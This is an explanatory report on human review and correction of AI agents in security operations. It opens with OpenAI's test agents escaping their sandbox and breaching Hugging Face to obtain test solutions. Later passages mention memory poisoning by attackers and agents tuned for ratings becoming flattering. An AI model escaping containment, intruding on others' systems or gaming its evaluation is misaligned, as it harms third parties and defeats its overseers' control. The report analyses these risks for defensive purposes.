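In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Agents running on these models escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find solutions to the test. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the main times:

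| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports suspicious network scanning; staff on call trace it to the test and advise that they need not stop it |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken over an internal software service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again through the rebuilt service |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server first discloses confidential data to the agents |
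| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents first run their own commands on a Hugging Face server |
| 12 July | Agents have administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of connected servers), less than 13 hours after running those first commands |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI starts the investigation that reveals its agents' role |

The intrusion took thirteen hours, which is fast for one of its size but long enough for a person to approve a response. The agents had secret data within moments, so no approval process could have prevented the first loss. But they did not run commands on a server until more than eleven hours later, so a person would have had time to act if Hugging Face had detected the first disclosure.

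The attack happened over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The incident is therefore at least as much a reason to improve on-call arrangements as it is to remove people from the decision.

OpenAI's early failure was one of judgement. Staff saw the scanning two weeks before the break-in, investigated it and let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) sums up the company's report as describing several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. By the four tests, a pause on 27 June would have been an easy choice, because it would have affected an internal experiment that OpenAI could restart later, and the evidence of unwanted activity was good. That is clearer in hindsight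 than it was to the people on call, who did not know what the agents would do next.

OpenAI has since changed its default from continuing a test to pausing it when staff are unsure about an alert. It now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they receive an urgent alert about a model's behaviour and cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also building a way to end tests automatically if the people it pages do not respond.

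The rule suits research because a mistaken pause usually does little harm. A hospital that applied it to its admissions system could turn away patients over a false alarm. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is the company's own assessment, made after it understood the incident, and an alert helps only if someone acts on it, as the events of 27 June showed.

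OpenAI's wider policy of bounded automatic responses agrees with the agencies' advice, but Brockman does not list those responses or define the "highest-impact" decisions that he leaves to people. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI would lock an executive's account automatically or leave that decision to a person. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to the incident by calling agents a potential "force multiplier" for defenders. It also repeated that risky actions need clear approval points and that people must be able to interrupt an agent.

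Some attacks, such as the one on Datadog's repository, move too fast for a person to approve a response, and even an automatic response may come too late. Automatic containment is most useful when an attacker takes minutes to spread and a person would take longer to approve it.

A person should also decide whether to restart a service. OpenAI removed the agents' access on 5 July and resumed testing two days later, but the agents soon found another flaw in the same service. The company now plans to specify who may approve restoration as well as who may order containment.

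Fast response can also fail because the AI is unavailable. When Hugging Face's staff began to analyse the attack, they sent its commands to commercial models. The models' safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so they blocked the requests. The team switched to a freely available model on its own servers and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face advises others to have such a model ready before an incident. A team that relies on an agent for containment should also check that its analysts can still isolate a computer by hand.

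## Does human review catch the model's mistakes?

An approval step helps only if the person approving notices when the tool is wrong. In one of the few direct tests, security analysts who saw an AI agent's mistaken all-clear on a phishing email missed the threat 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts who judged such emails without the agent. The analysts who saw the agent's verdicts therefore caught about half of its mistakes, but they also overturned many correct verdicts.

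### How review goes wrong

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job leaves people to watch a machine that rarely fails, which they do badly. They must also take over when it fails, using skills they no longer practise. In a 2010 review of later experiments, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that both experts and beginners rely too much on automated advice, and that training does not prevent it.

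*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice, as when an analyst isolates a healthy server because the agent recommended it. In an error of omission, the person overlooks a problem that the tool did not flag. Errors of omission cause the missed attacks that worried the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed.

The opposite of over-reliance is disuse, in which people reject or ignore correct output, often because of earlier false alarms. After a month of seeing an agent flag the nightly backups as data theft, an analyst may dismiss the alert when someone actually steals data.

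Reviewers also struggle to stay alert for a mistake that almost never happens. In the invented SOC whose agent had 95% recall, about one dismissed alert in 19,000 was real. An analyst who checked 96 of them per shift would come across a real one about every 200 shifts, so for most of a year checking would seem pointless.

Loss of skill is slower and harder to measure. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that a person nominally in the loop may gradually become less able to check the system's output. That seems plausible for security analysts too, but an experiment lasting a few hours cannot test it.

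Most of the evidence on over-reliance comes from other professions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), users of non-AI automated systems have made both kinds of error in aviation and monitoring tasks, and there is evidence of over-reliance on AI in medical diagnosis. The effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so a rate measured among doctors is a poor guide to the rate among security analysts, who also face deliberate deception.

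### Counting the errors that remain

Three rates determine how many errors are left after review:

- *e* is the share of the model's outputs that are wrong.
- *d* is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches.
- *f* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns.

The share of outputs that are wrong after review is then *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. The first term is the model's errors that the reviewer missed, and the second is the errors the reviewer added.

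Suppose a model is wrong 2% of the time, and a reviewer catches half of its errors but wrongly overturns 1% of its correct outputs. Of 1,000 outputs, 20 are wrong. The reviewer misses 10 of those and wrongly overturns an average of 9.8 of the other 980. That leaves 19.8 errors, compared with 20 without review.

Review lowers the total number of errors only if *e* × *d* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*. At an error rate of 2%, *d* must be more than 49 times *f*. This reviewer's *d* is 50 times *f*, which is just enough. If a new model halves the error rate to 1%, the same reviewer, with *d* and *f* unchanged, raises the total from 10 errors per thousand to 14.9.

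The total also doesn't show which kinds of error remain. If the model's 20 errors were all dismissed attacks, review leaves 10 missed attacks and about 10 needless escalations, a trade most teams would gladly accept. But if the 20 errors were all false alarms and the reviewer mistakenly dismissed real attacks, review removes 10 false alarms and adds about 10 missed attacks. The total is 19.8 in both cases, so a team should apply the formula separately to outputs that report a threat and those that dismiss one.

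### Phishing analysts who saw wrong verdicts

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested Microsoft's own agent on 167 outside security analysts. The agent sorts emails that employees have reported as suspicious. Each analyst classified 25 such emails as malicious or not, in one of three randomly assigned groups:

- 52 analysts worked without the agent, on emails in random order.
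- 56 saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation, with the emails it considered malicious at the front of the queue.
- 59 received the emails in the agent's order but did not know that an agent was involved.

The agent had classified all the original emails correctly, so Bono planted false verdicts for two emails in each queue, labeling one phishing email harmless and one harmless email malicious. The explanation for each false "harmless" verdict fitted the email, with no obvious contradiction. Bono also told the analysts who saw the verdicts that about 80% of the "malicious" verdicts and 95% of the others were correct.

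About 26 of the 56 analysts who saw the planted all-clear accepted it (46%), and about 9 of the 52 who worked without the agent missed the same kind of email (17%). The table applies the rates that Bono measured to 1,000 emails of each type.

| Agent's verdict | Who decides | Missed phishing | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (5% wrong) | The agent alone | 50 | 0 | 50 |
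| | An analyst who sees the verdict | 23 | 133 | 156 |
| | An analyst without the agent | 8.5 | 332.5 | 341 |
| Malicious (20% wrong) | The agent alone | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| | An analyst who sees the verdict | 96 | 108 | 204 |
| | An analyst without the agent | 144 | 96 | 240 |

Seeing the verdicts made the analysts more accurate overall. Without the agent, they wrongly suspected 35% of the harmless emails, and the agent's all-clears brought this down to 14%. Analysts who followed the agent were usually right, which is partly why over-reliance is hard to correct.

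Bono concludes that analysts gain little by reading emails that the agent labels harmless, because they tend to agree with the label anyway. Per thousand such emails, review catches 27 phishing emails that the agent missed and adds 133 false alarms, or about five for each phishing email caught. Review may still be worthwhile for a team that considers a missed phishing email much more than five times as bad as a false alarm, if it can spare the analysts' time. If only 1% of the "harmless" labels were wrong and analysts behaved the same way, review would add about 26 false alarms for each phishing email caught.

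The review that Microsoft's product keeps looks worse on these figures. Analysts check the emails that the agent flags as malicious, removing 92 false alarms per thousand but letting through 96 phishing emails that the agent had caught. At those rates, it might be safer to quarantine all of the flagged emails and let employees ask for the harmless ones back. However, the analysts were unfamiliar with the company whose emails they judged, and its own staff might overturn fewer correct verdicts.

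Bono also argues that the analysts with the agent did not accept its "malicious" verdicts without checking them. They spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the analysts without the agent did. 54% of them accepted the planted false alarm, while 48% of the analysts without the agent made the same mistake unprompted. The six-point difference could easily be chance, but with only one planted false alarm per analyst, the experiment could also have missed a real effect.

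Real mistakes may be harder to catch than the planted ones. Bono made his false all-clears from phishing emails that the agent had recognised. The emails that an agent misses are probably better disguised, and so harder for people to recognise too. The analysts were using the agent for the first time, so the experiment did not test whether months of mostly correct verdicts would make them less careful. Microsoft sells the agent and had no commercial reason to exaggerate the 46%, so that result is more convincing than the favourable ones.

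### Code reviewers who start from the model's list

In code review, the main danger is a flaw that the model doesn't mention. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 faults in 12 small programs and had 29 developers review them. The faults were ordinary quality problems, such as duplicated code and logic errors, not specifically security flaws. The researchers compared 72 reviews, of which 24 started from nothing, 24 from a review by GPT-4, and 24 from a list of every planted fault, which the researchers presented as automatically generated.

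The developers who started from GPT-4's review kept 89% of its points on average. GPT-4 had found about 42% of the planted faults, and these developers ended with a median of 50%, the same as those who worked without its review. If they had searched as well as the unaided developers, and if the faults they missed had been independent of the ones GPT-4 missed, they should have ended with about 71%.

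They fell short because they mostly stayed near the lines that GPT-4 had commented on. Together their reviews covered 371 different lines, compared with 484 for the unaided reviews. GPT-4 overlooked a serious fault in a program that was meant to convert numbers to hexadecimal (base 16) but used base 8. A reviewer who only accepts or rejects the model's findings cannot catch a fault that the model missed.

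The developers also concentrated on the listed lines when they had the complete list, so newer models may not change where developers look, although they will find more than GPT-4 did. Even the complete list saved no time, because the developers still had to check each point against the code.

*Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior* (Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini, 2025) describes another experiment, in which 76 freelance developers, in four conditions, wrote code for storing passwords. The researchers manipulated ChatGPT to give insecure suggestions and tested whether prompts to consider security, warnings about the suggestions or official guidelines helped. According to *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026), developers' over-reliance persists even under explicit warnings.

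Biolo and colleagues did not see this harm in a small pilot. Eight doctoral students repaired vulnerable Python programs, half of the time with help from GPT-4o-mini. Hidden tests checked whether each patch removed the flaw or only passed the tests the students could see. Two of the 16 unassisted patches passed only the visible tests, compared with none of the 16 assisted patches. The difference is too small to mean much, and nobody deliberately gave the students wrong advice. The researchers plan a main study with 60 developers.

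### The study of 148 analysts

Vendors often report better results. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) presents an experiment in which the alliance, a non-profit industry body, randomly assigned 148 security staff to work with or without Dropzone AI, an agent that investigates alerts. Dropzone AI says in *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents* that it commissioned the study. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) describes Dropzone as a corporate member that supports the project but has no influence on the content of its research.

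Each participant investigated two simulated alerts, one about unauthorised access to cloud storage and one about failed logins. The accuracy figures in the table come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025), and the times come from Dropzone.

| Alert | Correct conclusion, with the agent | Without | Time, with the agent | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud storage | 97% | 68% | 58 minutes | 105 minutes |
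| Failed logins | 85% | 63% | 30 minutes | 78 minutes |

Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives accuracy figures of 86% and 81% for the analysts without the agent. The alliance's headline claim is that analysts with the agent were 22–29% more accurate, measured in percentage points, and only the lower figures fit that claim.

These gains are large, but they measure how analysts perform with a tool that mostly helps. The alliance's article and press release mention no deliberately wrong advice. On the second alert, 15% of the analysts with the agent reached the wrong conclusion. Some may have followed a mistake by the agent, and others may have rejected a correct finding. The accuracy figures do not separate these two groups, which would need opposite remedies.

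Analysts with and without the agent both rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4. Virtualization Review takes this as a sign that the agent gave no false assurance. The ratings could equally mean that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, since the analysts without the agent were just as confident but wrong about a third of the time. A team therefore cannot find careless review by asking reviewers how confident they are.

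The study also offers some evidence on fatigue. The completeness of investigations fell from the first alert to the second, by 29% without the agent and by 16% with it. Part of the fall may be due to differences between the alerts, and handling two alerts in about three hours is a mild test of fatigue compared with a full shift of triage. The smaller decline with the agent is still encouraging, because tired analysts skip steps that software can carry out every time.

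### Which remedies have been tested?

Researchers have tested few remedies on security analysts. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that few experiments have examined how confidence scores and similar signals affect analysts' decisions. Much of the evidence for the usual remedies comes from other tasks.

The best-supported remedy is to have reviewers judge a case before they see the tool's verdict. According to *Trusting the Tool*, this reduces over-reliance in AI-assisted decisions, but Singh and colleagues note that it may also lead people to rely on the tool too little. Reviewers who judge first might perform like Bono's analysts who worked without the agent. Those analysts caught 83% of the phishing emails that the agent supposedly cleared, but suspected many more harmless ones. Judging first also uses up the time that the tool was supposed to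 save, so it suits rare and serious decisions, such as shutting down a service, better than a queue of thousands of alerts.

Tufano and colleagues suggest the same order for code, with developers submitting their own comments before they see the model's, but they did not test it. The calculated 71% gives a rough idea of what a team could gain, although people and models probably miss some of the same faults.

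Showing the evidence against a verdict, as in the request to lock the finance chief's account, has less direct support. Singh and colleagues describe research on tools that present pros and cons and leave the choice to the user. However, *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. In Bono's experiment, almost half of the analysts accepted a false all-clear that came with a plausible explanation, which is another reason to link each claim to the log search behind it.

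*ContextBuddy* (2025) describes an assistant that suggests relevant context for an alert and leaves the verdict to the analyst. In a user study with non-experts, the assistant raised accuracy by 21.1% and cut the time to check an alert by 24%. This supports giving reviewers useful context, but does not show how they would react to misleading context.

Shortening the queue saves the most time. Microsoft's product closes the emails that the agent considers harmless, and analysts read only the rest. Assuming the agent makes no mistakes, Bono calculates that analysts find 6.5 times as many phishing emails per minute, and attributes 83% of the gain to the shorter queue. With the planted error rates and a queue in which 20% of emails are malicious, they find about three times as many.

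The shorter queue also lowers recall somewhat if the agent makes mistakes. At the planted error rates, analysts and agent together caught 70% of the phishing emails, compared with 79% for analysts without the agent. After Bono adjusted for experience, the difference was four points and not statistically significant, but that does not show that the two methods catch equally many. At their measured rates, analysts who read the whole queue with the agent's verdicts would catch about 81%. Bono calculated the effect of the shorter queue from analysts who had read all 25 emails, so the experiment did not test whether people review more carefully when they have less to read.

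A team can plant known errors in its own queue, as Bono did, to measure *d* and *f*. His experiment did not test whether this also keeps reviewers alert. To estimate a *d* of around 50% to within ten percentage points, a team needs about 100 planted errors, which would take ten weeks at ten a week. The software must stop the planted cases from triggering a real response, and reveal the right answer as soon as the reviewer has decided. If the planted errors make mistakes much more common than usual, reviewers may look harder than they normally do, which would make the measured *d* too high.

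In a rotation of unaided work, each analyst would regularly handle some alerts without the agent's help. This is meant to prevent the loss of skill that Bainbridge described, but none of these experiments ran long enough to show whether it does. The unaided decisions would also give the team a comparison, like the group without the agent in Bono's experiment. But when an analyst and the agent disagree, the team cannot assume that the analyst is right, because the unaided analysts in that experiment were wrong about a third of the harmless emails.

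## How does a user's correction change the bot?

By itself, a correction changes only the case the analyst is working on. If an analyst reopens an alert that the agent dismissed, the alert goes back in the queue. But the next day the agent works from the same model, prompt and data, and will probably make the same mistake. Someone has to work out what the correction means, then turn it into a change to the tool or build software that does so.

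### What users' reactions reveal

| Reaction | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Whether the user liked the answer | Whether the answer was right, and what a better one would be |
| An overridden disposition | Which verdict the analyst preferred | Why, and whether the analyst was right |
| A written reason | Which fact the analyst thinks settled the case | Whether the fact is true, and whether it applies to other cases |
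| An edited draft | Which sentences the analyst would not sign | Whether the deleted sentences were wrong or just unnecessary |
| A rerouted message | Which team took the request in the end | Whether similar requests belong there too |
| Silence | Very little | Whether the user agreed, missed a mistake or never read the answer |

A team that reads only analysts' messages to the agent will miss most of their corrections. Banstola and colleagues compared drafts by the SOC AI Companion, a university SOC's assistant, with the reports analysts filed on 108 tickets. Analysts sent the Companion a follow-up message on only 17 tickets but deleted its recommended action on 34.

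The team still has to interpret these edits. In two cases, analysts deleted the recommendation because somebody had already disabled the account or a firewall had already blocked the traffic. Counting every deletion as the agent's mistake might teach it not to recommend sensible actions.

A team can learn more from several identical edits than from one. The Companion rated 40 alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of those came from one rule that detects Cloudflare tunnels, which make a private computer reachable from the internet. Analysts knew that students often set up such tunnels, but none of the Companion's tools held that information. The team could add a note about student tunnels, but should not instruct the agent to dismiss every tunnel, because an intruder on the same network could set one up too.

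Lack of use is the hardest reaction to interpret. In the first four weeks after the Companion became available, analysts used it on only three tickets. The logs didn't show why, but the analysts explained that they always attached screenshots of their sources to a report, and the Companion gave them only text. After the researchers added screenshots, use rose, and in the busiest week analysts ran 65% of their tickets through the Companion. A later change to the report's layout may also have increased use.

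Missing feedback can also bias a tool that learns automatically. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (2024), which describes Microsoft's system for recommending triage decisions, reports some bias in training because analysts do not grade every type of alert. If analysts grade mainly the alerts that annoy them, the tool learns most about those. A team can reduce this bias by asking analysts to grade a random sample of alerts, including ones that nobody has complained about.

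### What can the team change?

The person who maintains the agent can correct a mistake in several places. The example in the table is an agent that mistakes backups for data theft.

| What to change | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Tell the agent to consider backups before it suspects theft | May affect alerts the maintainer did not think of |
| Severity rubric (written criteria for rating a finding) | Define which transfers count as urgent | New ratings are no longer comparable with old ones |
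| Stored examples or memories | Save the analyst's reason for use on similar alerts | The software has to decide which alerts are similar |
| Skill | Add a backup check to the instructions for investigating transfers | A mistake affects every agent that uses the file |
| Tool access | Let the agent read the backup log | The agent can see more sensitive data |
| Routing | Send these alerts to the team that runs the backups | The agent's verdicts do not improve |
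| Model weights (the numbers a model acquires in training) | Train the model on corrected cases | It is hard to remove a single bad correction |

The right choice depends on why the agent was wrong. If it had no access to the backup log, the maintainer should grant access so it can check, because adding a sentence about backups to the prompt encourages it to guess. If it had the log and ignored it, the maintainer should change the instructions.

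Sometimes the detection rule is at fault, as when Slack's rule matched the letters "kmod" in a file path. The team can then correct the rule without changing the agent. But a rule that closes alerts automatically also keeps the agent from examining them, according to Microsoft's documentation for its triage agent.

Changing a prompt can lead analysts to keep more of a tool's draft without making the draft more accurate. Banstola and colleagues measured how closely the text of each final report matched the Companion's draft. The median match was 98% on the 55 tickets where analysts used their own prompts and 70% on the 38 where they used the original shared prompt. A revised shared prompt scored 94% on another 15 tickets, although the researchers had changed only the layout of the report.

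The groups had different analysts and alerts, so the difference in their scores doesn't prove that the prompts had an effect. It is still a reason to be cautious about measuring success by how little analysts edit, because a new layout cannot make a verdict more accurate.

### One correction, from reason to release

Suppose an agent escalates an alert about a database server that sent 400 gigabytes of encrypted data to an outside storage provider at 02:00. An analyst marks the alert benign and writes, "Nightly backup, happens all the time." The verdict is right, but the maintainer has to decide which other alerts that reason applies to.

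The maintainer learns from the backup team that 12 servers send copies every night to the company's own account at the storage provider, and that a log records each backup job. If the maintainer wrote a rule for one server, the agent would still escalate the backups of the other 11. A rule for all large transfers at night would cover every backup, but it would also stop the agent from escalating a thief's copying of the customer database at 02:00.

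The maintainer writes four possible instructions and tests each on 200 past alerts. Backups caused 190 of the alerts and data thefts caused the other 10. Some of the thefts were real incidents, and others were exercises in which testers played the attacker. The whole example is invented, including the results in the table.

| Instruction: dismiss the alert if... | Backups dismissed (of 190) | Thefts dismissed (of 10) | Correct verdicts |
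|---|---|---|---|
| it concerns a large encrypted transfer at night | 190 | 6 | 97% |
| the data went to the storage provider | 190 | 2 | 99% |
| the data went from this one server to the company's own account | 16 | 0 | 13% |
| the data went to the company's own account and the transfer matches a logged backup job | 171 | 0 | 90.5% |

With the instruction about transfers at night, the bot dismisses six of the ten thefts. The instruction about the storage provider produces the most correct verdicts, but with it the bot dismisses two thefts in which the attackers had rented storage from the same provider. Thefts, like Datadog's malicious pull requests, are too rare to affect overall accuracy much, so the maintainer has to count the dismissed ones separately.

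The maintainer chooses the instruction that refers to the backup log. With this instruction, the agent still escalates 19 backups whose log entries are missing, but an analyst can settle those quickly. The agent also needs permission to read the log, and the instruction must tell it to escalate if it can't find a matching job. Otherwise, the agent could dismiss a theft after a failed search, as many of the agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested did.

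Ten thefts are a small test, because a rule that hides one theft in four would still hide none of the ten about 6% of the time. The maintainer should add new cases as they occur and run each case several times, since a model can give different answers to the same alert. The test should also include unrelated alerts, in case the new sentence changes how the agent handles them.

The maintainer then saves the prompt under a new version number, along with the alert that led to the change, the test results and the name of the person who approved it. If the new version fails, the team can return to the old one and reopen the alerts that the new one dismissed.

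For the first two weeks, the new version runs in shadow mode, as BewAIre did, while the old version still decides what to escalate. After release, the team tracks how often the agent applies the instruction. Twelve servers should produce at most 12 such dismissals a night. A thirteenth may come from a new server or from an intruder who has added a job to the backup system, so an analyst should still see the first transfer of any new job.

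The instruction also needs a review date. If the company moves its backups to another provider, the old account may stay open with nobody watching it, and the agent would keep treating transfers to it as harmless.

### How OpenAI revised its severity ratings

OpenAI had to make similar corrections when its agents began to rate the severity of flaws in its code. The early labels were too broad and varied with the instructions the agents received. If a flaw dropped from urgent to moderate between two scans, it could mean that the code had become safer or only that somebody had reworded the prompt.

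OpenAI responded by versioning the rubric and prompts and adding repeatable evaluations. It also recorded the priority that reviewers expected for a finding, along with their reasoning. Engineers can then run a new version on old findings and see which ratings move closer to the reviewers' priorities. The recorded reasons help explain the remaining differences. For example, a reviewer may have rated a flaw as minor because outsiders cannot reach the service, a fact the agent did not have. In that case, giving the agent better information would help more than redefining "minor".

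Spot checks also caught weak and duplicate reports. OpenAI paused routing until it had improved how it removed duplicates, which spared other teams the extra work caused by a known fault they could not fix. The pause could also have delayed some genuine findings, so a team that copies this approach should still pass on urgent ones by hand.

OpenAI does not report how much the ratings improved or how often its reviewers agreed with each other. Its account is therefore a useful description of the method but weak evidence of how well the method works.

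OpenAI also stores lessons in skills and in files called SECURITY.md, which hold shared information about a system. Agents at every stage, from taking inventory of systems to repairing flaws, read this information and add to it. A single correction can therefore improve several stages at once, or spread a mistake to all of them.

### Teaching an agent directly, or letting it learn on the job

Microsoft lets analysts teach its triage agent, which grew out of the phishing agent that Bono tested. An analyst who disagrees with a verdict changes the classification and types a reason. At first, the software stores this reason only for auditing. To influence later verdicts, the analyst must select "Use this feedback to teach the agent" and have the software evaluate the feedback.

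The software then turns the reason into a lesson and shows it to the analyst. It also checks that the feedback is relevant and doesn't conflict with earlier feedback. If the analyst saves the lesson, the agent keeps it in memory and uses it as supporting evidence when a similar email arrives. Analysts can give feedback only once per alert, and only on email and collaboration alerts, although the agent also triages some cloud and identity alerts.

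The main strength of this design is that an analyst can overrule the agent on a single case, such as an odd email, without creating a lesson that changes the tool.

Microsoft also gives examples of good and bad feedback. One good example names Contoso.com, a fictional company, as the only permitted source of file-sharing emails, because "authorized providers" would be too vague for the agent to apply. Microsoft warns that the rule "Mass internal emails with attachments are phishing" would flag too many emails. Another bad example treats an email as legitimate if its subject line has a positive tone, which any attacker could imitate.

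Specific feedback can still be too broad. One of the recommended examples classifies any email as phishing if its subject contains a request for a billing transaction. At most companies, this rule would flag real invoices as phishing, though it might suit a company that handles all its billing elsewhere.

The preview shows how the software has interpreted the feedback, which helps the analyst catch a misreading. The analyst should still try the lesson on past emails, as the maintainer did with the 200 alerts. Any user with at least the agent's permissions can teach it, but only a security administrator can reject feedback. A team that uses the feature should therefore have an administrator review new lessons regularly.

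This method captures only what analysts can put into words. *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to capture some of the rest. The researchers, from George Mason University and the University of South Florida, want an agent to learn as an apprentice does, by working on real cases with an experienced analyst who corrects it.

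The system would record these conversations. A researcher with anthropological training would work in the SOC and take notes on what analysts assume but never tell the agent. The team would use both records to improve the agent, starting with its prompts. If better prompts were not enough, the team could train the model on outputs that analysts had corrected.

Albanese and colleagues warn that such an agent could reinforce or amplify an analyst's biases. To guard against this, the researcher would at first check every conversation and remove factual errors and misleading reasoning before the agent learned from it. Later, software would take over some of this filtering.

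The method is still mostly a plan. Its prototype does not yet learn from corrections, so testing it cannot show whether an agent can acquire unwritten knowledge this way. In a test on ten real tickets, the prototype found relevant information about the threat in eight, but invented details or made irrelevant connections in the other two. The method also requires a trained observer, which few SOCs have, although Albanese and colleagues argue that having one part-time or for a short stay would be enough.

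### When the feedback itself is wrong

Analysts often disagree about the same kind of alert. In an experiment in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026), three analysts worked on the same queue without seeing any model's scores and escalated 62.2%, 17.2% and 24.2% of the alerts. An agent that copied the most cautious analyst would escalate more than three times as many alerts as one that copied the least cautious.

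Averaging users' decisions would not settle which level of caution the organisation wants. That level can also change, so a correction that was right when a user made it may later be wrong. *REFINE* (2026), a paper on alert triage, treats shifting criteria as a more fundamental problem than staff shortages.

A second reviewer can reveal such disagreements before they affect the tool. For *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of incident response agents, one security engineer labelled each case and another reviewed the label. They disagreed on about 8% of cases and resolved them by discussion. As with an agent's verdicts, a team may find more disagreements if the second analyst judges the case before seeing the label. If the two still disagree, the head of the SOC should decide which standard applies and add it to the rubric before anyone changes the prompt.

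Analysts can also be right without being able to explain why. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 full-time analysts six cases from their own SOC and 30 minutes to judge them. The analysts got 60 of 72 decisions right (83%), but correctly explained only 22 of those 60. In one case, a firewall rule for developers had allowed some unusual traffic. Eleven analysts recognised the alert as false, but only one explained it properly.

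An analyst's experience and confidence did not reliably predict a good explanation. Many analysts complained of missing information, although nearly all of it was in the logs or the company's equipment database. They had about five minutes per case, so some may have known the reason but explained it badly. The right answer can also be hard to establish. The paper lists one case, about Windows connection checks, as a false positive, but a footnote calls it a true alarm because that computer should never have produced such traffic.

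These results are a warning for any team that turns analysts' reasons into rules, because a correct verdict makes the reason behind it look reliable too. The maintainer should look for a log entry or record that confirms the reason. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) describes an automatic evaluator of SOC reports that applies a similar standard. The evaluator criticised a report for dismissing an alert with phrases such as "this poses no issue" without describing the system concretely. A reason such as "Nightly backup, happens all the time" would deserve the same criticism until somebody found the backup job.

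Ratings can also mislead because users usually rate an answer before anyone knows whether it was right. A friendly all-clear may earn a thumbs-up even if it is wrong. Almost half of Bono's analysts accepted a false all-clear, and they would probably have rated it well too. If a team adjusts its agent to earn better ratings, the agent may become more reassuring without becoming more accurate. Ratings are better suited to judging tone, length and layout. The team should judge accuracy from later investigations and audits of closed alerts.

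A bad correction does more harm once it enters an agent's memory, because it can affect every similar case. An analyst may tell the agent to ignore alerts from a test network, then forget to remove the note when the network begins to handle customer data. An attacker might also try to plant a false statement in the agent's memory, either by putting it in a message the agent reads or by answering the agent's question from a stolen account.

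Microsoft's design offers some protection, because it limits who can teach the agent, keeps a record of all feedback and lets an administrator reject it. Its check for conflicts would not necessarily catch a false lesson that contradicts nothing in memory. A team that builds its own agent can add further safeguards:

- A person approves anything that comes from outside the SOC before it enters memory.
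- Each entry names its author and the alert it came from, and expires unless somebody renews it.
- An entry that could lead the agent to dismiss alerts must first pass a test on past attacks.
- The agent records which entries it used for each verdict, so that if one proves false, analysts can delete it and reopen the alerts it helped to close.

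## Can prompts be revised automatically from analysts' decisions?

In the backup example, a maintainer wrote and tested new instructions by hand. Software can do both, using a model to write the instructions. In the most relevant test so far, a system from the Chinese internet company Baidu rewrote an agent's instructions until the agent caught every threat in a sample of past alerts. On later alerts, the agent still caught every threat in three of four alert types, but it missed about a fifth of the threats in the other type.

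### How prompt optimisation works

Prompt optimisation is a search for better instructions, while the model's weights stay the same. It usually needs cases with known answers, such as past alerts that analysts dismissed or escalated. A typical round has four steps:

1. The agent works through a few of these labelled cases with the current prompt.
2. Software compares the agent's verdicts with the labels.
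3. A model reads the agent's reasoning, searches and mistakes, then rewrites the prompt.
4. The agent tries the same cases with the new prompt, and the software keeps it if the results improve.

The labels matter because, as Tsegai and colleagues found, a model that reviews its own verdicts without them often makes them worse.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used general method for revising prompts automatically. It keeps, and may build on, any prompt that does best on at least one case, even if another has a better average, because a weaker prompt may contain a lesson that the others lack. Reinforcement learning instead trains a model's weights by rewarding good results. Across six tasks, GEPA outperformed it by 6% on average and needed up to 35 times fewer trial runs. GEPA can also use written explanations from people, so a SOC could give it analysts' reasons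 for overriding a verdict, once someone has checked that those reasons are true.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes ACE, a method that adds to a playbook instead of rewriting a whole prompt. Each lesson is a separate entry, with counters for how often it helped or misled the agent. The researchers wanted to avoid losing detail in repeated rewrites. In one example with an older method, a model condensed its notes from 18,282 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to 122 in a single step. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had reached without notes.

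ACE can also learn without labels, from signals such as whether a program ran successfully. Alert triage offers few such signals, because closing an alert about a real attack doesn't cause an error.

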